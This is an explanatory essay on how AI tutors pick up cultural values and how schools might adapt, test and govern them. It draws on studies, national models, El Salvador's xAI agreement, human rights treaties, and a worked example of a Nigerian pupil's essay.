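*The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared how well models answered questions about particular cultures in the local language and in English translation. Models did clearly better in the local language when it was Chinese or French. Using the local language also helped when the model came from the region, as with Emirati models in Arabic. For most other languages, models did as well or better in English.

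*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that average cultural sensitivity across seven countries was almost the same for prompts in the local language (47.48%) and in English (47.54%). The local language did slightly better for Spain, France and Germany, and English did slightly better for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. One possible reason is that much of the detailed writing about non-European societies, such as travel writing and academic area studies, is in English. If so, the English answers may partly reflect how outsiders describe a place, which may not be what a school there wants. But Nigerians write a great deal about themselves in English, so the problem may be smaller for Kemi.

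Changing the language a model answers in and giving it a cultural role are not interchangeable. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) treats them as separate ways of adapting advice, and cites a study in which combining answers from several languages widened the range of perspectives. A school could have the tutor teach in Yoruba so that pupils can follow the lesson, and describe the local context in the system prompt.

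The choice of model should also depend on the language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average score over 91 languages, but another model beat it in 36 of them.

### Drawing on the national textbook

A tutor can look things up in a textbook before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Gurukul AI* (2026) describes a tutor that does this with India's national textbooks. Its developers cut the chapters into passages of about 4,000 characters and used software to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a pupil asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds those passages to the prompt the model answers.

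This takes more work and computation than adding a line to the prompt, because someone has to prepare the books and every answer uses more tokens. The books can be hard to prepare. *TeachMateGPT* (2026), a system that writes test questions from Bangladesh's Class 8 science textbooks, had to handle badly scanned or otherwise noisy text. Its developers say that teachers' requests may need clarifying and that the questions need checking before classroom use.

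*PustakAI* (Sharma, Naik and colleagues, 2025) aimed to measure how well models keep to the Indian syllabus, using questions on English and science for grades 6 to 8. All three projects are mainly about matching answers to the syllabus, so they provide little evidence on whether a textbook changes the values in a tutor's answers. The experiments that added a single attributed sentence or articles from state media are more relevant, because the models often followed the added text.

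A textbook would help most with Kemi's question about the radio, which it probably answers, and least with her essay. For the essay, the closest passage might be a page on how to write an introduction, and the rest would come from the model's defaults. The search also picks passages by similarity, so it could return an argument from one page and miss the reply to it on the next. A tutor that follows an old book will repeat its old norms, and the book may itself have been imported.

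### Rules for showing several views

A school can tell the tutor to present several local views rather than just one. A rule for a Nigerian essay tutor might read: "Where thoughtful people in Nigeria disagree, give the best reasons for at least two positions and do not say which is right. Do not do this with settled facts."

The earlier tests of system prompts showed that such instructions can widen the range of perspectives or preserve a historical dispute, but none of those tests involved pupils. The instructions can also lead the tutor to list positions and attach a nationality to each. If the tutor gives Kemi "the African view" and "the Western view", it misrepresents a disagreement within Ibadan as one between continents.

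Yao and colleagues describe two Singaporeans who agreed that air conditioning in a heatwave should be a personal choice. One ranked educating people with facts highest, followed by using resources wisely, while the other put freedom to choose first. A tutor that only sorted people into "for" and "against" would miss this difference. For Kemi's essay, a tutor should ask why someone thinks a daughter should stay, because duty to ageing parents and fear for her safety call for different replies.

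### Fine-tuning on local data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. It changes the model itself, so the new behaviour no longer depends on a prompt.

The closest example to a tutor for Kemi is AfriLangTutor, released in April 2026. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (*AFRILANGTUTOR*, 2026) started with dictionaries because most languages have one, even those with little other text. They collected 194,792 entries in ten African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, and native speakers checked them. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand entries into conversations between a learner and a tutor, including quizzes, translation practice and notes on culture.

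The researchers trained two general models on these conversations. They followed this with preference tuning on pairs of answers, in which Gemini had written the better answer and a smaller model the worse one. GPT-5.2 graded the results on four criteria: following instructions, quality of teaching, linguistic and cultural accuracy, and natural style. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | All ten languages, before | All ten languages, after | Yoruba, before | Yoruba, after |
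|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 69.9 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.9 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 66.6 |

These are substantial gains from a resource many languages already have. But AfriLangTutor teaches African languages to English speakers, in English. It would be of little use to Kemi, who already speaks Yoruba and needs help with percentages. The study also measured the quality of answers but not what learners learned from them.

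Its cultural content is also less local than its name suggests. Native speakers checked the dictionary, but Gemini, an American company's model, wrote the conversations around it. If Gemini has a superficial idea of a Yoruba naming ceremony, the training will pass that on. Native speakers reviewed 100 conversations in each language and judged the quality acceptable. They generally gave higher marks than GPT-5.2 did, and their marks differed from its marks more in Yoruba and Zulu than in some other languages, so an AI judge is a poor substitute for them.

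Adapting a model to a language evidently doesn't make it a good tutor in that language. Before any fine-tuning, four models that other developers had adapted to African languages averaged 32 to 41, while the general models averaged 51 to 60. Belay and colleagues suggest that the adapted models had trained on the wrong kind of material for this task, such as code and mathematics, and were not suited to teaching in English.

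Developers can also fine-tune a model on people's values. Yao and colleagues did this with survey answers, using each country's most common answer as the correct one. This method is simple, but it makes a divided country look unanimous. Survey data also goes out of date, and a model trained on it would keep giving the old answers.

Questionnaires are a weak guide to what people value in practice. Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's questionnaire answers could predict which of two values she would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Examples of how local people answer real questions should therefore be better training material than survey results, but they take much longer to collect.

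### Training a local model

The most expensive option is for a country or region to build its own model. Singapore's SEA-LION, which began in 2023, is one of the best-known attempts. It is one of two models in a S$70 million programme, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). Tan, a Singaporean minister, described SEA-LION as grounded in the region but not a competitor to the leading models.

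AI Singapore, the national programme behind SEA-LION, bases recent versions on other developers' models. The research paper *SEA-LION* describes versions that build on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and support 11 languages. One version 4 model is based on Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's page *AI Singapore*, and another on Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* shows that version 4.5 also starts from a Qwen model and keeps its tokenizer.

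The local share of the training text is small. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the Qwen model had learned from 36 trillion tokens before its developers added 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages:

100 billion / 36 trillion ≈ 0.28%

Text that comes last in training can matter more than its share implies, and the original 36 trillion probably included some Southeast Asian text already. The extra training seems to have helped with language. Alibaba Cloud reports that the model led a Southeast Asian benchmark among open-source models below a certain size. But the benchmark ranks models by ability, so it doesn't show that the model shares the region's values. The region includes Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore, and probably has no single set of values to share.

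There is some evidence that models reflect the values of the country that built them. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found this in American and Chinese models, and found that changing the prompt's language generally made no significant difference. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites a comparison with a similar result. But Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found much the same pattern of values in Chinese and American models. China and the United States also build models from scratch on an enormous scale, so even a clear result there would be weak evidence about a small country that adapts an existing model.

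Local models do not always know more about their own country either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, gave ten models questions in six languages, mostly from citizenship tests and public exams. One Korean question asked which festival was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. Here is how four national models compared with GPT-4o in their home languages:

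| Language | National model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

Only the Chinese model scored highest on questions about its own country. The comparison puts the Thai model at a disadvantage because it is small and cheap to run, and all these models are now old. The test also measured knowledge, and someone can know every Korean holiday without holding Korean views about parents. Chae and colleagues cite a separate study that found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic text.

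Re3Culture, by Yao and colleagues, tests values more directly because it includes SEA-LION 4.5 along with Japanese and Korean models. Asking these regional models to play a member of the community improved their answers, as it did with general models. But a substantial gap remained, and a random sample of people from the community was a better guide to its values. A ministry should not assume that a local model will have local values, though one may still be worth having for its command of the language, its cost or its independence from foreign companies.

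### A local model in a Taiwanese school

In *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door*, Thian describes a pilot of TAIDE, Taiwan's local model, that began at Rende Elementary School in Tainan in September 2024. A team from the National University of Tainan built a chatbot that helps children practise Taiwanese and English, and relatives could join in. The first obstacles had little to do with values. The team had started with a translation model from Meta, which struggled with Taiwanese expressions in the school's materials.

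Logging in was complicated enough to disrupt lessons, so the team gave pupils scratch cards with a code. Some teachers were reluctant to use AI at all. In interviews, they said they feared that their lack of skill would disrupt lessons and that the system would add to their workload. The team simplified the interface, visited to demonstrate it and helped when something broke. The school paid teachers for part of the extra time and set aside a room with better equipment and internet access.

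Like SEA-LION, TAIDE provides a language model that others can build on, but it focuses on one society and languages such as Hokkien and Hakka. The finished tutor uses TAIDE for translation but an OpenAI model, which the team fine-tuned, for speech recognition. A system prompt limits the chatbot's topics and the length of its replies.

Translation practice gives a tutor fewer chances to convey values than an essay does, and Thian reports no measurements of what the children learned or came to believe. The pilot is useful mainly as a warning that a ministry could spend its whole budget on the model and have nothing left for the teachers who have to make it work.

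### What local teachers and communities do

All of these measures need local people at some point, and the easiest way for them to contribute is to write examples. A teacher in Ibadan could write fifty word problems with Muslim and Christian names, believable prices and several kinds of household, which would guard against the narrow choice of names seen in the word-problem audit. Local writers did similar work for *Sesame Street*.

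Reviewing answers takes more care, because if reviewers only choose the answer they prefer, their choices will mostly reflect things other than values. Yao and colleagues looked at an existing set of conversations about values and controversial topics in which users had explained why they preferred an answer. About 56% of the explanations mentioned helpfulness and 30% factual accuracy, but only 11% mentioned agreement with the user's values. Reviewers should therefore name the values they see in an answer and say which should come first.

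The choice of reviewers also matters. In Re3Culture, the average difference between groups within a community, such as age groups or regions, was 0.31, almost as large as the 0.35 between communities. So five teachers from one school cannot represent Nigeria, or even Ibadan. Reviewers should also know whether they are being asked for their own opinion or for what people around them expect, because the answers differ.

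Teachers need some control over the tutor once lessons begin. Lianhe Zaobao's *教师：AI评改系统实用 可依循学生能力和学习目标调整* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes an AI essay marker that about 30 Singaporean secondary schools tried. Teachers could adjust the writing goals and the comments to suit their pupils. Kemi's teacher could use similar controls to stop the tutor from calling "she has a right to choose" the stronger thesis.

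The strictest control is to approve every message, as human tutors did in the Eedi trial. That is unrealistic for a teacher with 40 pupils, since 15 messages each would mean 600 in one lesson. She could instead read a sample, correct any errors and have the corrections added to the system prompt so that they apply to the next class. If only the company can edit the prompt, the company decides whether to add them.

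The teacher should also be able to switch the tutor off, for one topic or altogether. She can do this in practice only if she has a lesson that works without the tutor and knows enough to judge when to switch it off. According to *All primary, secondary and JC teachers to complete compulsory AI modules* (Tushara, 2026), Singapore is making all its school teachers complete three AI training modules by 2027, and its pupils start using the education ministry's own AI tools in Primary 4 with a teacher supervising.

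### A test before launch

A school system can check a tutor before any pupil uses it. Suppose Oyo State, where Ibadan is, wants to know whether a tutor gives different advice in English and Yoruba. It would need to test the finished tutor, with its system prompt and textbook, because the model alone may behave differently.

Teachers, parents and pupils first write realistic requests in which values matter, such as Kemi's essay question. In Re3Culture, people used only questions they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance, realism and how far their culture would differ from others on them. Some requests should start in Yoruba and some in English, since a set written entirely in English would contain only what English speakers think to ask. Bilingual speakers then translate each request into the other language, making a pair with the same meaning.

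The tutor answers each version several times, in a new conversation each time. Local raters who read both languages give every answer two separate scores:

- **Correctness**, from 1 to 5: whether the answer is accurate, complete and clear enough for the pupil.
- **Values**, from 1 (puts family or community duty first) to 5 (puts personal choice first). Neither end is the right answer.

If raters give each answer a single score, a low score for clumsy Yoruba could be mistaken for a difference in values. Raters should come from different age groups, religions and neighbourhoods, and at least two should score each answer so the school can see where they disagree.

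The number of pairs determines how small a shift the test can find:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here n is the number of pairs, and d is the smallest average shift between the languages that the school wants to detect, in points on the five-point scale. The standard deviation of the differences within pairs, English score minus Yoruba score, is s, which a small pilot can estimate. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real shift, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d.

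If s is 1 and the school wants to detect a shift of 0.3 points, the calculation is 2.8² × 1² / 0.3² = 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 87.1, which rounds up to 88 pairs. Other targets need very different numbers:

| Shift to detect (d) | Pairs needed when s = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 88 |
| 0.14 | 400 |

Ten pairs can reliably detect only a shift of about 0.9, nearly a whole step on the scale, and the formula slightly underestimates the pairs needed when the number is that small. The last row uses the size of the language effect that Jeripity Venkata reported for two models. The 7.84 is half the 15.7 in the formula for a trial with pupils, because here the testers compare each request with its own translation instead of comparing two separate groups.

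Repeated answers help, but they can't replace new requests. The variation in the differences has two sources:

s² = p² + 2r² / k

Here p is how much the underlying shift varies from one request to another, r is how much the tutor's answers to the same request vary, and k is the number of answers to each version. The 2 is there because answers vary in both languages. If p² is 0.6 and r² is 0.2, one answer to each version gives an s² of 1 and requires 88 pairs. Five answers reduce s² to 0.68 and require 60 pairs. The school would need at least 53 pairs however many times the tutor answered.

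Collecting five answers to each version of 60 pairs also means rating 600 answers, compared with 176 for one answer to each version of 88 pairs. A sensible compromise is to use 88 pairs and collect repeated answers for only some of them. The repeated answers also show how differently the tutor might treat two classmates who ask the same thing.

The 88 pairs are enough for only one comparison. Separate results for essays and history, or for Hausa as well as Yoruba, would need about 88 pairs each. Even then, the test would miss a real shift of 0.3 one time in five, so finding no shift does not prove that the answers match across languages. An average of zero can also hide large shifts in opposite directions, for example if the Yoruba answers favour the family on marriage and the individual on careers. The school should look at the differences by topic before concluding that the tutor teaches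 the same values in each language.

A shift doesn't show which language has the better answer. To find out how either answer compares with local opinion, the school should ask the raters and other local people to answer the same requests before they see what the tutor wrote. Their answers will vary, so the school can compare the tutor's with the whole range instead of an average. The school should keep the requests and repeat the test whenever the company updates the model, because the updated tutor may answer differently.

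## Who should decide what an AI tutor teaches

A ministry could test its tutor before launch and find that it favours personal choice in English and family duty in Yoruba, but somebody would still have to decide what the tutor should teach. El Salvador plans to put AI tutors in all its public schools, and it is unclear who will decide this there.

### El Salvador's agreement with xAI

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to bring its model, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils in El Salvador within two years. xAI (2025) promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring developed with the government. The longer Spanish announcement, in Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, adds that the partners will set rules for governance, auditing and safety, and describes Grok as putting objectivity and truthfulness first.

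Neither announcement covers who writes the system prompt, who decides how Grok answers a disputed question, or whether parents and teachers can read its instructions. Following the curriculum settles only some of these questions. President Nayib Bukele has called the 1992 peace accords that ended the country's civil war a farce, and a pupil could easily ask Grok whether he is right. The promise of objectivity isn't much help either. Earlier in 2025, according to Newsday, xAI had to take down Grok posts that appeared to praise Hitler.

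On 2 October 2025, El Salvador's education minister, Karla Trigueros, banned "inclusive language" in public schools. The Tico Times' *El Salvador Bans Inclusive Language in Public Schools* (2025) lists forbidden forms such as "amigue", a gender-neutral word for "friend", and "todos y todas", which combines the masculine and feminine words for "everyone". According to En Segundos' *Bukele prohíbe el lenguaje inclusivo en las escuelas públicas de El Salvador* (2025), Trigueros said the ban would ensure good Spanish "in all material and content" and protect children from ideological interference.

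That seems broad enough to cover an AI tutor, though she wrote it ten weeks before the xAI agreement. If a girl writes "todos y todas" in an essay, the tutor could mark it as a mistake, ignore it, or use the same words in its reply. It is unclear from the announcements whether xAI or the ministry would choose.

The company and the government might also agree. Buyl and colleagues found that xAI's model was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. If they do agree, the main risk would be to Salvadoran families who disagree with both, and people who see the problem only as one of foreign values would overlook that risk.

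The ministry teaches other values openly. Under the courtesy rules that El Salvador's Ministry of Education (2025) issued, pupils who finish a month without demerits receive an honourable mention. DW reports that some teachers' unions called the new discipline rules, which include military-style haircuts, a militarisation of education. The unions could object because they could read the rules. The new curriculum was harder to judge because, in November 2025, teachers in San Salvador still did not know which topics the ministry's new books would add or drop (El Salvador Now, *Educators, unions await details on curriculum overhaul*, 2025).

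### Good results from an unnamed tutor

In September 2026, Bukele announced that pupils in 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had scored about as well as the German and Swedish averages on PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test for individual schools. Martínez (2026) reports in *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas* that a week earlier Musk had written "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador". Readers of both statements might assume that Grok had taught these pupils.

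The published accounts do not establish which supplier served the pilot schools. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that the pilot had run for just over a year, so it began months before the xAI agreement. The wider reform had started with ten schools in 2024, according to *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026). *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) names three suppliers, Grok and the education companies Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, but does not identify the pilot's supplier.

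The scores are also weak evidence for any AI tutor. Bukele acknowledged a selection effect because the schools joined based on their buildings, internet connections and willingness to take part, according to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026). Teachers in the pilot got extra training, and El Salvador in English (2026) reports that their attendance rose. Only 1,198 pupils took the test. National PISA scores rose much less between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in science, 3 in mathematics and 2 in reading, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026).

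Carranza (2026) reports in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* that the programme has already reached more than 1,000 schools and that Bukele wants it in every public school within 18 months. Outsiders can't check a tutor's values if they don't know which model it uses. A maths tutor in Lima, Peru, is more transparent. The World Bank's *Eligiendo Mi Camino* names Anthropic as the AI provider, uDocz as the company that builds the platform, and the regional education directorate as the body that aligns it with the curriculum. Parents in Lima therefore know whom to ask about a disputed question, although the list doesn't settle who decides it.

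### What governments have promised parents and children

Two treaties cover much of this dispute. Nigeria and El Salvador have ratified both. The United States, where xAI and several other leading developers are based, has signed both but ratified neither. In any case, the treaties bind governments, not companies, so a ministry that buys a tutor remains responsible for what the tutor teaches.

Article 13(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits governments to respecting parents' liberty to have their children receive religious and moral education "in conformity with their own convictions". The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 1999 that this still allows public schools to teach the general history of religions and ethics, if the teaching is unbiased and objective. A school that teaches one particular belief has to offer exemptions or alternatives.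 A tutor that taught Kemi one church's view of marriage would therefore need an opt-out, but one that described several churches' views probably would not.

Article 29 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child lists the aims of education, which include respect for the child's parents, for her own cultural identity, language and values, for the national values of the country she lives in, and for other civilisations. They also include preparing her for life in a free society in a spirit of "equality of sexes". These aims are often compatible, but they conflict in a family that thinks university is for sons, and Article 29 has no rule for ranking them.

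A third treaty, on discrimination against women, is more specific. Article 10 commits governments to removing stereotyped ideas of men's and women's roles from education, in particular by revising textbooks and teaching methods. Nigeria and El Salvador have ratified this treaty too.

Children have rights of their own. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a child who can form her own views may express them in matters that affect her, and adults should give them weight according to her age and maturity. Kemi is 14, so her opinion should carry considerable weight, though perhaps it should not settle the matter. Under Article 30, a child who belongs to an ethnic, religious or linguistic minority must be free to enjoy her group's culture, practise its religion and use its language. An Igbo boy in Ibadan could invoke Article 30 against a tutor that treated Yoruba customs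 as if everyone shared them.

Developers have no comparable claim in these treaties. Their best claim is the right of any supplier to refuse work. A company could, for example, decline a ministry's request to build a tutor that reports pupils' political opinions. This right does not entitle the company to choose the values its tutor teaches a million pupils, but it in effect chooses them if it ships its defaults and nobody else gives instructions.

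### Matching the national average

One way to avoid foreign values could be to make the tutor match local survey answers. This has advantages over relying on a company's unexamined habits, because the figures are public, they come from people who live in the country, and anyone can compare the tutor with them.

Kemi's essay is about a daughter who wants to study away from home. About a third of Nigerians in the World Values Survey thought that university was more important for a boy. One way for a tutor to match the survey is to always take the majority's side, which would favor the daughter in Nigeria. In a country where most people thought university was more important for a boy, the same rule would have the tutor tell girls that their education matters less.

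Or the tutor could express each opinion as often as people hold it. Then, in a Nigerian class with 21 girls, about seven would hear that university matters more for boys:

21 × 1/3 = 7

That would reflect Nigerian opinion very accurately, but it would be a bad way to teach. The tutor would have imposed a local value on those seven girls instead of a foreign one.

It is also unclear whose average to use. The figure would differ for Nigeria, Oyo State, Yoruba speakers and Muslims in Ibadan, so the choice of group would determine the answer. An average based on adults would leave out girls of Kemi's age. A question about boys and girls at university also doesn't cover how a family should weigh one daughter's plans against its other needs.

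A tutor tied to average opinion would also make it harder for opinion to change. In many places where girls' education is now widely accepted, its supporters once had to argue against most of their neighbours. Surveys are better used as a warning than as a way to set the tutor's views. If a tutor's advice is far from anything people in Ibadan would give, the school should find out why, and may still decide that the tutor is right.

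### Four kinds of comment on one draft

People who reject averages still disagree about what should replace them. Suppose Kemi's draft argues that the daughter should stay because her parents need her at home. Four common positions might lead a tutor to write:

| Position | Comment on the draft |
|---|---|
| Follow the national curriculum | "The exam asks for three supporting points. You have two." |
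| Hold to universal rights | "Would you say the same if she were their son?" |
| Present several views | "What would someone who disagrees with you say?" |
| Defer to the family | "Ask your parents how they would decide, and why." |

All four comments are reasonable, but a tutor that always made the same one would teach Kemi a view about who should settle such questions.

### The national curriculum

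Supporters of letting governments decide can point out that somebody has to choose what a country's schools teach, and that voters can at least remove a government where elections are fair. A government's syllabus is public, every pupil sits the same exam, and parents know who is responsible for it.

Countries also differ about what education is for. In Asia Times, Barkin describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about education, using the Indonesian word *pendidikan*. The answers centred on individual development, personal autonomy, critical thinking and jobs, and largely left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian traditions have long emphasised. Indonesia has good reason to want its own idea of education in its schools, and an American company has no obvious right to replace it.

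But governments also use curricula for their own benefit. China's politics textbooks raised students' trust in officials, and a tutor could influence students more than a book, because it can respond to each pupil's doubts and keep a record of them. Curricula also don't cover much of what a tutor writes. A syllabus may require Kemi to write an argumentative essay, but it is unlikely to specify which thesis the tutor should call strong.

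Some governments now regulate what models may write. Under China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, services for the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard tests models for this with two sets of questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the first set, which contains questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so it can't pass by refusing to discuss those subjects. A national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025.

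In 2025, China's education ministry published separate guidelines for schools, under which primary pupils should not use open-ended text generators on their own.

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not bind a school in Ibadan. But a Nigerian company can build a tutor on a Chinese model, and a school that used it could unknowingly expose its students to the pro-government leaning that Alali and colleagues found in DeepSeek.

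A US executive order of July 2025 requires AI models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. People who consider diversity programmes a matter of fairness would not call that neutral. The order doesn't cover schools, but the English announcement of El Salvador's agreement, quoted in AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI Launch First Nationwide AI-Powered Education System*, also promises "Truth-Seeking AI".

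The European Union's AI Act focuses on how schools use AI. It classes systems that evaluate pupils' learning or decide on admissions as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. It does not specify what a tutor should tell a pupil about family duty.

### Universal rights

A rights-based tutor would protect people whom majorities and governments tend to overlook. It would help Kemi argue either side, but would not treat "girls need less education" as just another local opinion. Almost every government has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, so this approach is hard to dismiss as a foreign imposition.

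The school could test such a tutor by submitting the same essay twice, once about a daughter and once about a son. Family illness, lack of money and a duty to younger siblings are reasons for either to stay home. If the tutor accepts these reasons only for the daughter, or praises only the son for ambition, it is treating the sexes differently. The school can run this test without taking a view on whether anyone should leave home.

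But treaties state rights in general terms, and somebody has to interpret them. Many governments ratified the children's convention with reservations, some of them on religious grounds. The treaties don't specify whether an 18-year-old daughter who defies her parents is exercising a right or failing in a duty, and many people would say she is doing both. If a company in California answers that question its own way and calls the answer universal, Nigerians may reasonably object to the company's interpretation even though they accept the treaty. This position works best as a set of limits on what a tutor may teach, and gives much less guidance on what to teach within those limits.

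### Several views

The third position is an attempt to avoid choosing. UNESCO's 2023 *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, which is not binding on governments, leans this way. UNESCO warned that models tend to repeat the dominant views in their training text, and recommended that pupils learn to question the answers and keep forming their own opinions. It also wanted education authorities to check tools for bias and cultural suitability before schools adopt them, and governments to set a minimum age of 13 for using chatbots independently.

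In 1976, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Danish parents who objected to compulsory sex education. It held that a state may teach such subjects if it does so in an "objective, critical and pluralistic" way and does not try to indoctrinate.

This approach helps Kemi learn, because considering the other side improves an essay. It also suits disputed history, where a tutor can attribute each claim to the people who make it.

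However, giving both sides is also a choice, because somebody has to decide which views are respectable enough to include. Some parents object to presenting several views at all. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), Christian parents in Tennessee complained about school readers that exposed their children to many beliefs without presenting the parents' own as the true one. The appeals court ruled that exposure to an idea does not force anyone to accept it. That is sensible as law, but the parents had noticed that a child who learns to see her family's faith as one option among several has learned a value that her family may reject.

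The same applies to the daughter's essay. Asking "What are the arguments on each side?" suggests that the matter is open to argument, which is already taking a side in a household where a father's decision ends the discussion.

### The family

Parents usually know their child better than a ministry or a company does, and they live with the results of what the child is taught. AI tutors also remove an old practical objection to giving parents a choice, which is that a teacher with 30 pupils can't easily run two lessons at once. A tutor can give each pupil different material with almost no extra work. A Maryland school district raised a similar objection in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), arguing that there were too many requests to opt out to manage. The US Supreme Court ruled that the district had to let religious parents withdraw their children from lessons with storybooks about gay and transgender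 characters while their case continued.

That ease is also a danger. If every family could adjust the tutor, some would make sure it never showed their daughters an argument for leaving home. In Kemi's essay, the parents are one side of the dispute, so letting them instruct the tutor would be like letting one party choose the judge. They may also disagree with each other.

Many parents could not supervise a tutor because they don't know what their children use. In a Pew Research Center survey of American parents of teenagers in autumn 2025, 51% said their teenager used chatbots and about three in ten were unsure. ACTS Social reports that 64% of the teenagers said they used them, and that 79% of the parents were comfortable with chatbots for finding information but only 18% for emotional support or advice. Nigerian parents may feel differently, but the gap suggests that parents can accept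 a tutor for one purpose and reject it for another.

### Different deciders for different requests

The positions clash less if different ones can govern different parts of a tutor's work. The national curriculum is a good enough authority for the percentages problem and the question about the radio, provided that local teachers check the examples and the tutor may mention rival inventors. For the essay, the tutor should help with whichever side the student takes and raise the best arguments for the other, and the daughter-and-son test can set a limit.

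Once Kemi says she is the daughter, no single position works well. The tutor could help her work out what she wants and what worries her parents, then help her plan a conversation with them. It shouldn't decide for her or assume that her parents are an obstacle. If she writes that she is afraid of them, or that they plan to marry her off, encouraging that conversation could put her in danger, so the tutor should direct her to a teacher or another trusted adult. Someone at the school has to be ready to handle such cases before students start using the tutor.

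This arrangement still gives a lot of power to whoever sorts the requests. A government that wants to avoid criticism can call an ongoing dispute settled history, and a company can label a contested moral claim as a safety rule. Pupils, parents and teachers can only challenge such decisions if they can see them. At a minimum, a school system should publish the name of the model, the tutor's standing instructions and the office that handles complaints. Some pupils would read the instructions to find ways around them, but this is a small drawback compared with the benefit of publishing them. El Salvador could publish all three for its tutors without waiting for its new rules on governance and auditing.
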